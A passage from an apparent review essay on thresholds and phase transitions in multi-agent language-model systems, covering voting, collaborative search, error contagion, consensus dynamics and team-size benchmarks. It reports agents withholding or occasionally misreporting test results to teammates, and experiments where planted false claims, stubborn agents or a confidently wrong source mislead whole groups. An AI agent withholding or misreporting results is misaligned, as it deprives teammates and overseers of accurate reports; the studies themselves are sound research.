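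Meyerson and colleagues succeeded with votes from a single model despite this result, probably because their agents could find the right move and only sometimes made random errors. Voting removes random errors but not shared ones, and a model with a misconception will usually repeat it. A sharp voting threshold is therefore plausible for routine work in small steps, but much less so for questions that the models find hard for the same reasons.

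### Agents that check one another's claims

Voting treats each question separately, but the parts of a proof or program constrain one another. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) models this kind of task as a large set of true-or-false claims and a set of checks that each cover a few claims. In the model, some agents fail to settle their claims, some checks give no result, and some messages get lost. The mathematics comes from error-correcting codes, which use similar checks to recover missing data.

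In the simplest case, a check reports whether the number of true claims it covers is odd or even, so it can settle a claim once all its other claims are known. Suppose every claim belongs to three checks, every check covers six claims, and agents initially leave a share ε of the claims unsettled. If x is the share of messages from claims to checks that are still blank, the next round gives

x′ = ε(1 − (1 − x)⁵)²

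A message stays blank only if the agent didn't settle the claim and neither of the claim's two other checks could settle it. When ε is below about 0.43, x falls to zero and the network settles nearly every claim. Just above that value, the process stalls with about 20% of claims unsettled, and at ε = 0.44 it stalls with about 28% unsettled. Because this transition is discontinuous, a slightly better set of agents could turn a job that always stalls into one that finishes.

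Real checks usually work differently. A passing software test may confirm all the claims it covers, but a failing one identifies the false claim only if all the others are known to be true. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also derive thresholds for such checks, assuming that any result that arrives is correct and that failures are independent. These assumptions are reasonable for a proof checker but not for agents that are confidently wrong.

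### Searching together

Agents can also correct one another during a search by reporting which ideas have failed. Zheng and colleagues model this as a transition into an absorbing state, meaning one that a system can't leave. A search reaches this state when no wrong hypotheses remain, just as an epidemic does when nobody is infected any more.

In the model, each agent keeps a list of candidate answers, each of which is a set of guesses. In every round, an agent tests m candidates and sends the results to d neighbours. It then deletes the candidates that its own or its neighbours' results rule out, and extends each remaining candidate by one guess in b different ways.

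Let q be the probability that one result from a neighbour rules out a particular wrong candidate. A neighbour that sends m results rules it out with a probability of about mq, so the candidate survives the results from all d neighbours with probability (1 − mq)^d. Each survivor produces b new candidates. The number of wrong candidates is therefore multiplied in each round by

r = b(1 − mq)^d

The full equation also subtracts the candidates that agents eliminate with their own tests, which matter little while there are many wrong candidates. Wrong candidates multiply if r is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Setting r = 1 gives the critical communication degree:

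d_c = ln b / (−ln(1 − mq)) ≈ ln b / (mq)

The factor r has the same role as the branching ratio in Huberman and Hogg's 1987 search model, except that messages from other agents, rather than a better rule of thumb, bring it below 1. If b is 2 and mq is 0.1, d_c is 6.6. After ten rounds, 100 wrong candidates become about 102,000 without links, 184 with six neighbours per agent, 64 with seven and fewer than one with twelve.

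The formula for d_c doesn't include the number of agents. As with the giant component, a growing team therefore gets closer to the threshold only if its members also gain neighbours. This happens on a shared message board, where every agent sees every result, so each new member gives everyone else another neighbour.

### Why only some searches have a threshold

Zheng and colleagues divide searches into four types, according to how much one failed guess reveals about other candidates.

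In a needle search, such as guessing a password, a wrong guess rules out only itself. Wrong candidates don't branch, so there is no growth in errors for communication to overcome, and Zheng and colleagues set d_c to zero. Links can stop agents from repeating one another's guesses, but the main benefit of a larger team is more attempts, as in pass@n.

A chain search consists of steps that agents have to do in order, such as following a series of pointers in which each one reveals the next. If the chain has C steps and can be completed at one step per round, the team succeeds if it has at least C rounds and fails otherwise. Adding agents or links can't change that, so the threshold depends on the time allowed and there is no critical number of links.

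Hierarchical searches branch. An engineer might first find the faulty subsystem, then the faulty component, then the faulty line of code. Ruling out one component helps only the agents looking inside it. After t rounds there are b^t possible paths, so a result is relevant to a given candidate with probability b^(−t). As the search deepens, agents spread out and fewer of their results are useful to one another, so the required number of links per agent grows with the number of rounds. With b = 2 and m = 1, the formula gives about 5 links for ten rounds, 11 for twenty and 22 for forty. A team of 20 could not have enough links for the forty-round search, since each agent can have at most 19 neighbours.

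In a factorizable search, the same guesses recur in many candidates. If a machine fails only with a particular combination of settings, evidence against one setting eliminates every combination that includes it. After t rounds a candidate contains t guesses out of L possible ones, so a refuted guess eliminates it with probability t/L. If the search has T levels, the critical degree is approximately

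d_c ≈ 2L · ln b / (mT)

Deeper searches need fewer links here, because longer candidates offer more ways to be ruled out.

Zheng and colleagues' simplest test case has 16 possible guesses, four of which make up the answer, with b = 2 and m = 1. The formula gives 2 × 16 × 0.693/4 = 5.5 links, but the table of results in the paper puts the prediction at 6.10. The simple formula replaces −ln(1 − q) with q, which is accurate only when q is small. Using the exact logarithms for all three rounds of branching would lower the prediction to 5.1. But the appendix explains that messages arrive one round late, so every inbox is empty in the first round and communication eliminates nothing. The candidates still double three times, but neighbours' results reduce them only twice, with q = 2/16 and then 3/16:

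d_c = 3 · ln 2 / −[ln(1 − 2/16) + ln(1 − 3/16)] = 2.079/0.341 = 6.10

The same calculation reproduces the table's prediction of 10.90 for a larger task with 46 guesses and six levels.

### What happened with real agents

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory with 40 agents on three factorizable searches. The first was the artificial task with 16 guesses. In the second, agents looked for the combination of inputs that caused a fault in an aircraft collision-avoidance program. In the third, they had to work out which four of 16 possible forces governed a moving object. Each agent started with eight candidates and had 0, 8, 16, 24 or 39 neighbours.

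Agents that followed fixed rules behaved much as predicted. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the predicted and measured critical degrees scored 0.93, 0.97 and 0.94 on the three tasks. The measured values for the physics task were on average 17% higher than predicted.

For language-model agents, the results depended heavily on whether the agents shared what they found. In one condition, software automatically sent every true result an agent found to its neighbours. In another, the agents had the same shared goal but chose what to report and to whom. The table gives the measured critical degree under automatic reporting, then when agents chose.

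| Model | Failed guesses reported when agents chose | Artificial task (predicted 6.1) | Aircraft software (predicted 10.9) | Physics (predicted 6.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 52% | 6.6, then 12.8 | 12.8, then 17.7 | 8.8, then 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% | 6.6, then 16.0 | 12.9, then 29.2 | 8.3, then 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 73% | 6.4, then 7.9 | 10.5, then 12.9 | 11.0, then 13.0 |
| GPT-6 luna | 84% | 6.9, then 7.1 | 10.1, then 13.7 | 8.2, then 8.5 |

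The agents misreported at most about 1% of results, but they often didn't report results at all. Models that reported less had larger increases in critical degree when they could choose whether to report (a correlation of −0.91). Telling agents to maximise their own performance instead of the team's made little further difference, so selfishness probably doesn't explain why they often didn't report.

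Even with automatic reporting, no model clearly beat the theory's prediction, which assumes that agents choose tests at random. Zheng and colleagues had hoped that capable models would choose better tests, but agents tended to build on guesses that others had already confirmed, left wrong guesses untested and duplicated one another's experiments.

More reasoning effort usually made this worse. When Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-6 luna's effort through five settings, the critical degree almost always rose or barely changed. The agents converged on whatever looked most informative, and the number of different guesses they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 on the aircraft task and from 14.2 to 8.8 on the physics task. Yet individual agents were at least as likely to finish the search as they were at lower effort. A team with a higher critical degree therefore gets less out of each link, but it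 isn't necessarily less capable.

These measurements are also less precise than they look. Most of the critical degrees for the artificial task lie between 0 and 8, but no team had between 1 and 7 neighbours per agent, so values such as 6.6 are straight-line interpolations between two measurements. The theory predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the growth factor, but the language models did not satisfy several of its other assumptions.

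### A turning point rather than a sudden success

Zheng and colleagues state that a search with a finite number of rounds shows a smooth crossover. Their approximate formula for the chance of success is 1/(1 + A), where A is the number of wrong candidates left at the end. At the critical degree, as many wrong candidates remain at the end as there were at the start. With 40 agents and eight candidates each, that is about 320, so the chance of success is 0.3%.

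For the artificial task, the formula gives a success rate of 10% with about 17 neighbours per agent, 50% with 23 and 90% with 29. These neighbour counts are probably too high, because the formula ignores the agents' own tests, which matter more as the list of wrong candidates gets shorter. But wrong candidates begin to decline at the critical degree of 6.1, which may still be well below the number of neighbours needed for likely success. An evaluator who counted only successful searches could therefore miss the turning point.

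The crossover becomes sharper as searches get deeper. In a separate test with 80 rule-based agents, Zheng and colleagues increased the number of levels from three to eight, and the range of degrees over which success rose from 10% to 90% narrowed markedly relative to its midpoint. This sharpening came from deeper searches rather than larger teams, and the exact widths are uncertain because they ran only eight searches at each degree.

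Cooperation can also speed up a search without any threshold. In 1991 Clearwater, Huberman and Hogg described experiments in *Science* in which groups of simple programs solved arithmetic puzzles with letters standing for digits. The programs posted hints on a shared blackboard. The results suggested a superlinear speedup, meaning that a group of n agents could be more than n times as fast as one. Independent agents making random guesses can't normally achieve this, but a hint can save every other member from searching a large part of the possibilities. Superlinear growth is steeper than the concave curve for independent attempts, but it needn't involve a jump.

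### When links spread the error

In the search model, links help because agents pass on test results that are almost always true. If agents pass on unchecked claims instead, links spread mistakes in the same way, because each additional neighbour is another chance to pick one up.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim through a network. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β, and an agent drops the claim with probability δ. While few agents hold it, the claim spreads if

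β · ρ(A) > δ

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. If every agent reads the output of d others, ρ(A) equals d. The claim then spreads when agents pick it up from their neighbours faster than they drop it.

When Xie and colleagues fitted this model to real teams of language-model agents, they found hardly any correction. In a decentralised team β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025, and in a team with a central hub δ was zero. Depending on the structure, between 82% and 100% of agents ended up holding the false claim. At these values, any network that contains a loop is far above the threshold, so adding links can speed up the spread but can't trigger it. The criterion also counts a one-way chain as safe because its spectral radius is zero, although a false claim can travel all the way down it.

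Xie and colleagues then added software that traced where each claim came from and intervened when an unsupported one began to spread. It prevented the error from taking over in at least 89% of runs. In the model, such a tool can lower β or raise δ without removing any links.

A network may need many links to be accurate but few to keep false claims from spreading. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) works out when a network can meet both requirements. In its example, each of 32 agents has a 65% chance of being right on its own, then takes a majority vote among its own answer and its neighbours'. To be right 90% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours. But a false claim spreads if a × τ × d is above 1, where a is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim, τ is the exposure through each link, set at 0.12, and d is the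 number of neighbours each agent has.

If a is 1/6, every possible network is safe. If it is 1/3, agents can have between 16 and 24 neighbours. If it is 2/3, the upper limit falls to 12, and no network is both accurate and safe. A moderate change in how easily the agents are misled can therefore eliminate every acceptable design.

The trade-off depends on how agents communicate. If each agent divides a fixed amount of attention among its neighbours, extra links weaken the existing ones, and Niu and colleagues show that the threshold no longer depends on the number of links. Agents that post to a shared channel are probably closer to the case where extra links don't weaken existing ones, since one message can reach any number of readers at full strength.

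The change at the threshold is again gradual in networks of realistic size. In simulations with a = 1/3, the chance that a false claim reached at least seven of the 32 agents rose from 4.6% with 16 neighbours to 19.6% with 30, although the theoretical threshold lies between them at 25. Niu and colleagues also tested six agents based on the model grok-4.3. When each agent had two, four or five neighbours, an average of 0.67, 1.33 or 1.67 of them accepted a planted error in the first round. But the prompt told agents how reliable each source was, and they followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The share of exposed agents that accepted the error was always one third, because the experimenters had given two of the six agents a private source less reliable than the false report. The experiment confirms that an error misleads more agents when each agent has more neighbours, but it doesn't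 show how easily agents mislead one another in ordinary work.

Coding agents can pass on errors without exchanging messages. In *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, Russo (2026) examined 33,105 changes that agents had proposed to 2,731 public software projects, and counted two changes as linked if they were open at the same time and modified the same file. For example, one agent might introduce a mistake about dates and another might then adjust its own code to match, so that undoing the first change would no longer fix the program.

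For each project, Russo calculated how often a fault would have to cross a link to keep spreading. If every change is linked to 21 others, a fault that crosses one link in 20 can keep spreading. A few heavily shared files lower this threshold further, just as hubs lower the threshold for connectivity. The thirteen projects with thresholds below 5% contained 42.5% of all the changes. Russo recorded which changes overlapped but not how often faults passed between them, so nobody knows whether any of these projects has crossed its threshold.

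## Whether large groups of agents can agree, and at what size agreement fails

A group that can correct its errors may still be unable to settle on one answer. Some tasks depend directly on agreement. For example, ten agents writing parts of one program have to use the same file format, even if either of two formats would work. Agreement is also the behaviour with the best-documented phase transitions in groups of language-model agents, because researchers can reduce it to a choice between two options and count the agents on each side.

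### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) studied this kind of arbitrary choice in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, first posted in 2024 and published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Half the agents start with the opinion "k" and half with "z". At each step, the experimenters pick one agent at random, show it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and ask it to choose one to support. The agent has no memory and doesn't see its own earlier choice. The prompt gives no reason to prefer either letter and doesn't mention agreement.

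Let m be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, so that m is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent picks either side with equal probability. If the group is split 60 to 40, the agent joins the larger side 60% of the time at β = 1 and 77% at β = 3.

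Those figures show why 1 is the critical value. At β = 1, an agent follows a small majority almost exactly in proportion to its size, so a small lead neither grows nor shrinks on average. With a weaker force small leads fade, and with a stronger one they grow. The average choice of an agent that updates is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm), so the group stops drifting when

m = tanh(βm)

When β is 1 or less, the only solution is m = 0, so the agents are evenly split. Above 1, a lasting majority appears. The larger side holds 75% of the agents at β = 1.1 (m = 0.50), 93% at β = 1.5 (m = 0.86) and 98% at β = 2 (m = 0.96). This is a continuous phase transition, and physicists use the same equation for a magnet in which every part influences every other part equally.

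A group can keep a lasting majority without being unanimous, and unanimity needs a stronger force in a larger group. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent still picks the minority opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment, which falls below one only when β exceeds (ln N)/2. At β = 2, a group of 50 has one dissenter on average and is unanimous roughly a third of the time, while a group of 1,000 has 21 dissenters and is practically never unanimous.

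De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia counted a group as coordinated only if every agent agreed, which is another case of all-or-nothing scoring. In both of these groups, 98% of the agents are on the same side, which would be enough for many jobs. If β falls below 1, the problem is much more serious, because then no majority lasts.

### The size at which agreement failed

For most of the models, the majority force, β, weakened as the group grew. The critical group size, where β falls to (ln N)/2, was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the required value of about 3.5 at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The time a group needs to agree grows only with the logarithm of N below the critical size but exponentially above it, so a large group won't agree within any practical period.

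In this experiment, coordination broke down as groups grew. A group of 150 Llama agents split repeatedly into smaller groups, and only the small ones stayed together. Better models could agree in larger groups. With 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on the MMLU exam, but this trend is a poor guide to current models because it is based on fewer than ten models, all long out of date.

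The weaker models could identify the larger side. When De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia asked models for the most frequent letter in nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo coordinated in groups of hundreds, while GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to follow the majority even in groups of 20. The models differed in how they responded to a list of other agents' opinions.

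### A majority force that did not weaken

A study published in May 2026 by some of the same researchers found no such decline. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave nine newer models 100 pairs of mostly political opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". Models have preferences about such topics, so the formula needs a second number, the bias h:

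P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A bias of 0.2 has the same effect on an agent as a shift of 0.2 in m. Most of the experiments used 50 agents, but the researchers also tested three models on three pairs of opinions in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents. As the groups grew, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. The researchers suggest that a longer list of other agents' opinions weakens the influence of the model's own preference and may increase the pressure to conform.

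Several differences between the two studies, including the models used, could explain the conflict. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini are newer than any model in the first study, where the force weakened least in the strongest models. If the newer models' critical sizes are above 500, the two results are compatible.

The first study randomly swapped the meanings of "k" and "z" to cancel any preference for a letter. This mixes two curves with opposite biases, and the mixture is flatter than either curve. With a majority force of β = 2 and a bias of 0.3, the mixture's slope at an even split is what an unbiased majority force of only 1.4 would produce. If the preference for one letter grew with the length of the list, the majority force would therefore appear to weaken. The measured letter preferences were mild at 50 agents, so this effect probably explains at most part of the decline.

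The prompt's wording may also matter. The first study's prompt called the other agents "friends", while the second study's called them AI agents. In the first study, two of five alternative prompts gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve, and in the second, the fitted values shifted with the wording. Neither study varied the model, the opinions and the prompt separately across group sizes. Running Llama 3 70B with the 2026 prompt, and the newer models with meaningless letters as the opinions, would show which of these matters.

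The disagreement is about how badly large groups fail, which depends on whether the majority force, β, weakens as the group grows. With a constant β, a group can stay unanimous only up to about e^(2β) agents, or 55 at β = 2 and 400 at β = 3. Even beyond that limit, a constant β of 3 keeps over 99% of the agents on one side however large the group becomes. If β keeps falling with size, the majority eventually disappears.

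### Majorities that stay after their cause has gone

A strong majority force can also hold a group in a position that its members wouldn't choose on their own. When β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, the equation for the steady state has two stable solutions, one on each side. The bias has to be below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is 0.14 at β = 1.5, 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3. A stronger majority force can thus preserve a majority against a stronger bias. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for GPT-5 mini.

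One pair that met this condition was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split always moved to the first opinion. When 90% of the agents started with the second, almost every group kept it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues then added 35 stubborn agents, which always supported the second opinion, to a group that held the first. The group switched to the second and kept it after the stubborn agents left. With the energy pair, which has only one stable solution, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only temporarily.

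The transition is discontinuous. As the number of stubborn agents rises, the group keeps its opinion up to a tipping point and then switches abruptly. The number then has to fall well below that point before the group switches back. The formula predicted the tipping points closely across models and opinions. In some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group's size were enough to cause the switch.

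The transition is among the clearest jumps yet measured in groups of language-model agents, but it changes which opinion a group holds, not what the group can do. It also puts better models at a disadvantage. In the three model families compared at two sizes, the larger model usually had the stronger majority force, which lets more agents coordinate but also makes it easier for a temporary minority to have a lasting effect on the group's opinion.

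### Agents that meet in pairs

Agents in a large network rarely see everyone's opinion. In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and each proposes a word. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that language-model agents can settle on a shared word this way, and that the group can favour one word over another even when its members individually favour neither.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) examines what happens as the population grows. When two agents meet, they gain 100 points if they propose the same word and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. To simulate very large populations, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities instead of running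 the model every time.

Larger populations still reached agreement, and the word they settled on became more predictable. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, 63% of runs ended on the favoured word in the smallest population shown, rising to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the population grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Adding agents could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

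Large populations failed to agree in only two cases, both with Llama, on the word pairs "old"/"young" and "less"/"more". Flint and colleagues caution that their setting differs fundamentally from one where agents see the whole population. In the naming game, an agent sees only its last few meetings, whether the population has 20 members or 20,000, so growth can't weaken its response by giving it a longer list to read. The agents also earn points for matching. A large group may therefore agree more easily if its members never see the whole group.

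### When agreement is a matter of luck

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains why small populations are unpredictable. In Tanaka's model, each agent has a probability of saying each word. A speaker picks a word at random according to its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that word. The listener treats the random choice as evidence, and later speakers pass on its effect, so a population with no initial preference can develop one. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with random genetic drift. It would not happen if speakers could transmit their probabilities directly.

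A slight bias h in what speakers say competes with this drift. If each message contains w words, the probability that the favoured word wins is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−wNh/α))

At a population of about α/(wh), the outcome goes from being decided mostly by luck to being decided mostly by bias. With α = 0.2, h = 0.01 and one word per message (w = 1), that is 20 agents. The favoured word wins 60% of the time with 8 agents, 98% with 80 and practically always with 800. Each added agent raises this probability by at most about 1.25 percentage points, and by slightly less than the one before, so the change is smooth.

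GPT-4o agents behaved in much the same way when they chose between "Dog" and "Cat". With 8 agents the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 it was always "Cat". When GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents chose between neutral labels, the number of exchanges before agreement grew roughly with the square of the population, as the theory predicts. Ten times as many agents therefore need about a hundred times as many exchanges, or ten times as many per agent.

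Tanaka concludes that agreement alone is not evidence of collective reasoning. Eight agents may agree because of one chance event early on, while 800 may agree because of a bias too small to notice in any single agent. Their agreement isn't much reason to trust the answer in either case.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

In real debates, early agreement can make a group worse at its task. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had ten GPT-4.1 nano agents discuss which stocks to buy over seven rounds. At low sampling temperatures, which make a model's output less random, an initial preference for American stocks became a consensus within a round or two, and the portfolios did worse than at higher temperatures. Groups of six agents that compared the quality of two chatbot answers showed a similar pattern, and agents based on GPT-3.5 agreed to favour answers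 from GPT-3.5.

Okawa explains this with the same kind of magnet model, in which randomness weakens the pull of the majority. In groups this small, the transition is a gradual crossover, and mixing different kinds of agents makes it more gradual. The role of temperature is less certain. Both studies led by De Marzo found that temperature barely affected how agents followed a majority, over ranges of 0.2 to 1.0 and 0.1 to 0.5. Randomness may matter more when agents write arguments than when they reply with a single opinion.

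### When correct agents pull harder

Agreement improves a group's performance if correct answers attract more followers than wrong ones. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 9,600 communities of 32 agents each. Two thirds of the communities worked on mathematics problems and the rest on political statements. Each problem had two possible answers. In each of eight rounds, agents saw messages from contacts they tended to agree with and others they tended to disagree with, then answered again. Each message gave the sender's answer and one reason for it.

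On the mathematics problems, the majority was right more often after discussion than before. For all four models, discussion corrected a wrong majority more often than it overturned a right one. The initial majority came from 32 agents that hadn't communicated, so discussion improved on independent voting, though it also used far more computation.

To explain the improvement, El and colleagues fitted a version of the magnet model that measures how strongly each contact affects an agent's next answer. Contacts the agent tended to agree with had 11% to 17% more influence when their answer was correct than when it was wrong, depending on the model. Contacts it tended to disagree with also pushed it away from wrong answers more strongly than from correct ones.

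In a rough calculation where only friendly contacts count and correct ones have 15% more influence, the two sides balance when about 46.5% of the agents are right. A group that starts slightly above that level would tend to move towards the correct answer even though most of its members are wrong, while a group that starts at 40% would tend to move away from it. This threshold resembles the 50% threshold for independent voters, but is a few points lower. The calculation ignores each agent's own leaning, which the full model includes and which can help or hurt.

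The experiment made discussion unusually valuable, because the researchers kept the questions on which agents' repeated answers varied most and told the agents to give a gut answer without working through the problem. An agent free to calculate might not have needed the others. Discussion also moved opinions on topics with no correct answer. On the political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right.

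Every fitted community was on the ordered side of its critical point, where weak opinions give way to strong ones. But El and colleagues located that point by varying the noise in the fitted formula, not in the agents, so the real agents never crossed it. The study also didn't test whether larger groups gain more from discussion. One additional experiment used 64 agents, half based on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The formula still predicted their next opinions with a balanced accuracy of about 80%, but the experiment wasn't designed to isolate the effect of size.

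### Many agents but few independent opinions

A large group can pool its members' knowledge only if it gives weight to many of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, measure this with an effective sample size. Suppose each agent starts with an independent estimate of some quantity and the group's final estimate is a weighted average of them. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the weights, which add up to 1, the effective sample size is

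1 / (q₁² + q₂² + …)

A group's effective sample size is the number of agents if all have equal weight, and 1 if one agent has all the weight. The typical error of the group's estimate is a single agent's error divided by the square root of this number, so a group with an effective sample size of 8 has about 35% of the error of a single agent, even if it has 1,000 members.

The model adds a limit on how many sources an agent takes in. When agents attend only to the most prominent sources, and these are the same for nearly everyone, the effective sample size stays at 8 or below no matter how large the population grows. Liu and colleagues call this herding. When agents spread their attention evenly over their contacts, the effective sample size can equal the population size, but only if every agent has the same number of contacts.

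That last condition rules out many common designs. In a star-shaped network of 1,000 agents where each agent repeatedly averages its estimate with those of its contacts, the central agent ends up with half the weight, so the effective sample size is about 4, even with the widest attention. A central agent that only collected the others' independent reports and weighted them equally would avoid this problem, so the loss comes from the repeated averaging as well as the shape of the network.

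Liu and colleagues also tested the idea on groups of agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, 24 agents each had a different clue and had to combine them, but the agent in the most influential position was confident in a wrong answer. Software controlled how many sources each agent saw, and increasing that number raised accuracy by 64 percentage points. The same change raised accuracy by 61 points in a game where 16 agents tried to identify a hidden opponent in the most influential position.

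Narrow attention caused the collapse only when the planted source was present. Adding agents didn't help. The group followed the planted source at every size tested, from 8 to 24 agents in the first task and from 6 to 16 in the second. Reducing the weight of sources that received too much attention did help. On the task with separate clues, making this adjustment after each round raised accuracy from 10% to 61% during the discussion, with the same agents and clues.

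## What happens to measured performance as agents are added

The most direct way to look for a jump is to give the same tasks to teams of different sizes and plot their success against the number of agents. Researchers testing language-model agents this way have found curves that rise, fall, stay flat, or rise and then fall. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks, the budget, and the quantities plotted on each chart.

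### An S-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis

In *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) built MacNet, a system of agents based on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. Each node in the network is an agent that writes or revises a piece of work, such as a program. Each link has a critic that tells the next agent what to improve. The work moves along the links in one direction, and agents see the latest version but not the conversation that produced it. Qian and colleagues tested six network shapes with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 nodes.

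Average quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. They called this pattern "collaborative emergence" and described it with a logistic curve, where N is the number of nodes:

f(N) = γ / (1 + e^(−β(ln N − α))) + δ

Here δ is the lower limit of quality, γ is the height of the rise, α sets its midpoint and β sets its steepness. A logistic curve usually means that growth accelerates before it levels off. But this formula contains the logarithm of N, not N itself. Since e^(−β ln N) equals N^(−β), we can write N₀ for e^α and get

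f(N) = γ · N^β / (N^β + N₀^β) + δ

The slope of this curve is

f′(N) = γβN₀^β · N^(β−1) / (N^β + N₀^β)²

If β is 1 or less, N^(β−1) stays constant or shrinks as N grows, and the denominator increases. The slope falls from the start, so each node adds less than the one before, as in pass@n. The table shows this for β = 1 and N₀ = 16.

| Nodes | Share of the total rise reached | Gain from the last doubling (points) | Average gain per added node (points) |
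|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | – | – |
| 2 | 11% | 5 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 9 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 33% | 13 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 50% | 17 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 67% | 17 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 80% | 13 | 0.4 |

These numbers form an S-curve that appears to take off between 4 and 16 nodes if the horizontal axis gives each doubling of the number of nodes the same width. With ordinary spacing, the curve gets less steep throughout.

If β is above 1, growth accelerates at first. With β = 2 and N₀ = 16, each node adds more than the one before until there are about nine, but even then a node adds only about 4% of the total rise. β would have to be about 6.3 for the curve to go from 10% to 90% of its rise within a single doubling of the number of nodes.

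So whether MacNet had anything like a jump depends on β, but Qian and colleagues don't give the fitted values, only saying that the formula's four constants differ between network shapes. They also don't state the base of the logarithm. If it is 2, the curve is concave only when β is at most 0.69. The good fit is also weak evidence for the S shape, because a curve with four adjustable constants can pass close to seven measurements even if the true curve has a different form.

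### Nodes are not the same as work

The number of nodes also doesn't show how much work a larger network does. MacNet puts one agent at each node and another, a critic, on each link. A fully connected network of 64 nodes has 2,016 links and so 2,080 agents, while a chain of 64 nodes has 63 links and 127 agents. Doubling the number of nodes in the fully connected network roughly quadruples the number of critiques.

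This alone can produce a take-off. Qian and colleagues counted the different issues that agents raised while writing software in a layered network. Networks of up to eight nodes raised about a dozen, and networks of 16 or more raised several dozen. They explain the increase with the same pass@n formula, where n is the number of critiques and p is the chance that one critique raises a particular rare issue. They assume n grows with the square of the number of nodes.

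Suppose each critique has a 1% chance of raising the issue, and every link of a fully connected network produces one critique. Networks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes then produce 6, 28, 120 and 496 critiques, and their chances of raising the issue are 6%, 25%, 70% and 99%. The chance seems to jump between 8 and 16 nodes, although each critique adds slightly less than the one before. Performance can therefore follow an S-shaped curve as nodes are added, even when there are diminishing returns to the amount of work.

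### Four benchmarks in one average

The quality score in the MacNet curves averages four benchmarks: exam questions, short programs, larger software projects, and sentences that must combine given concepts. Qian and colleagues report the four scores separately only for networks of about four nodes. The table compares these scores with those of a single agent that reasons step by step. All scores are out of 100.

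| | Exam questions | Short programs | Software projects | Sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 35 | 61 | 72 | 62 | 58 |
| Chain | 66 | 37 | 81 | 59 | 61 |
| Star | 45 | 55 | 77 | 74 | 63 |
| Tree | 34 | 49 | 80 | 77 | 60 |
| Fully connected | 68 | 51 | 78 | 55 | 63 |
| Layered | 28 | 49 | 76 | 72 | 56 |
| Random | 69 | 52 | 81 | 59 | 65 |

Every network did worse than the single agent on short programs. The chain gained 31 points on exam questions but lost 24 on short programs, and its average across benchmarks rose by only 3. The average could also hide a real jump, since a 40-point gain on one benchmark would raise it by only 10.

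Part of the rise may come from longer output. In the software task, 16 nodes produced work 7.5 times as long as one node did, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that longer work tends to score better on measures that reward completeness. A longer program may well be better, but the curve doesn't show how much of the rise comes from quality and how much from length alone.

### One agent against a few

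Averages hide even larger differences between benchmarks in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, who compared single agents with teams of up to four. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and organised the teams in four ways: agents that worked separately, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. Across all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

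| Benchmark | Single agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
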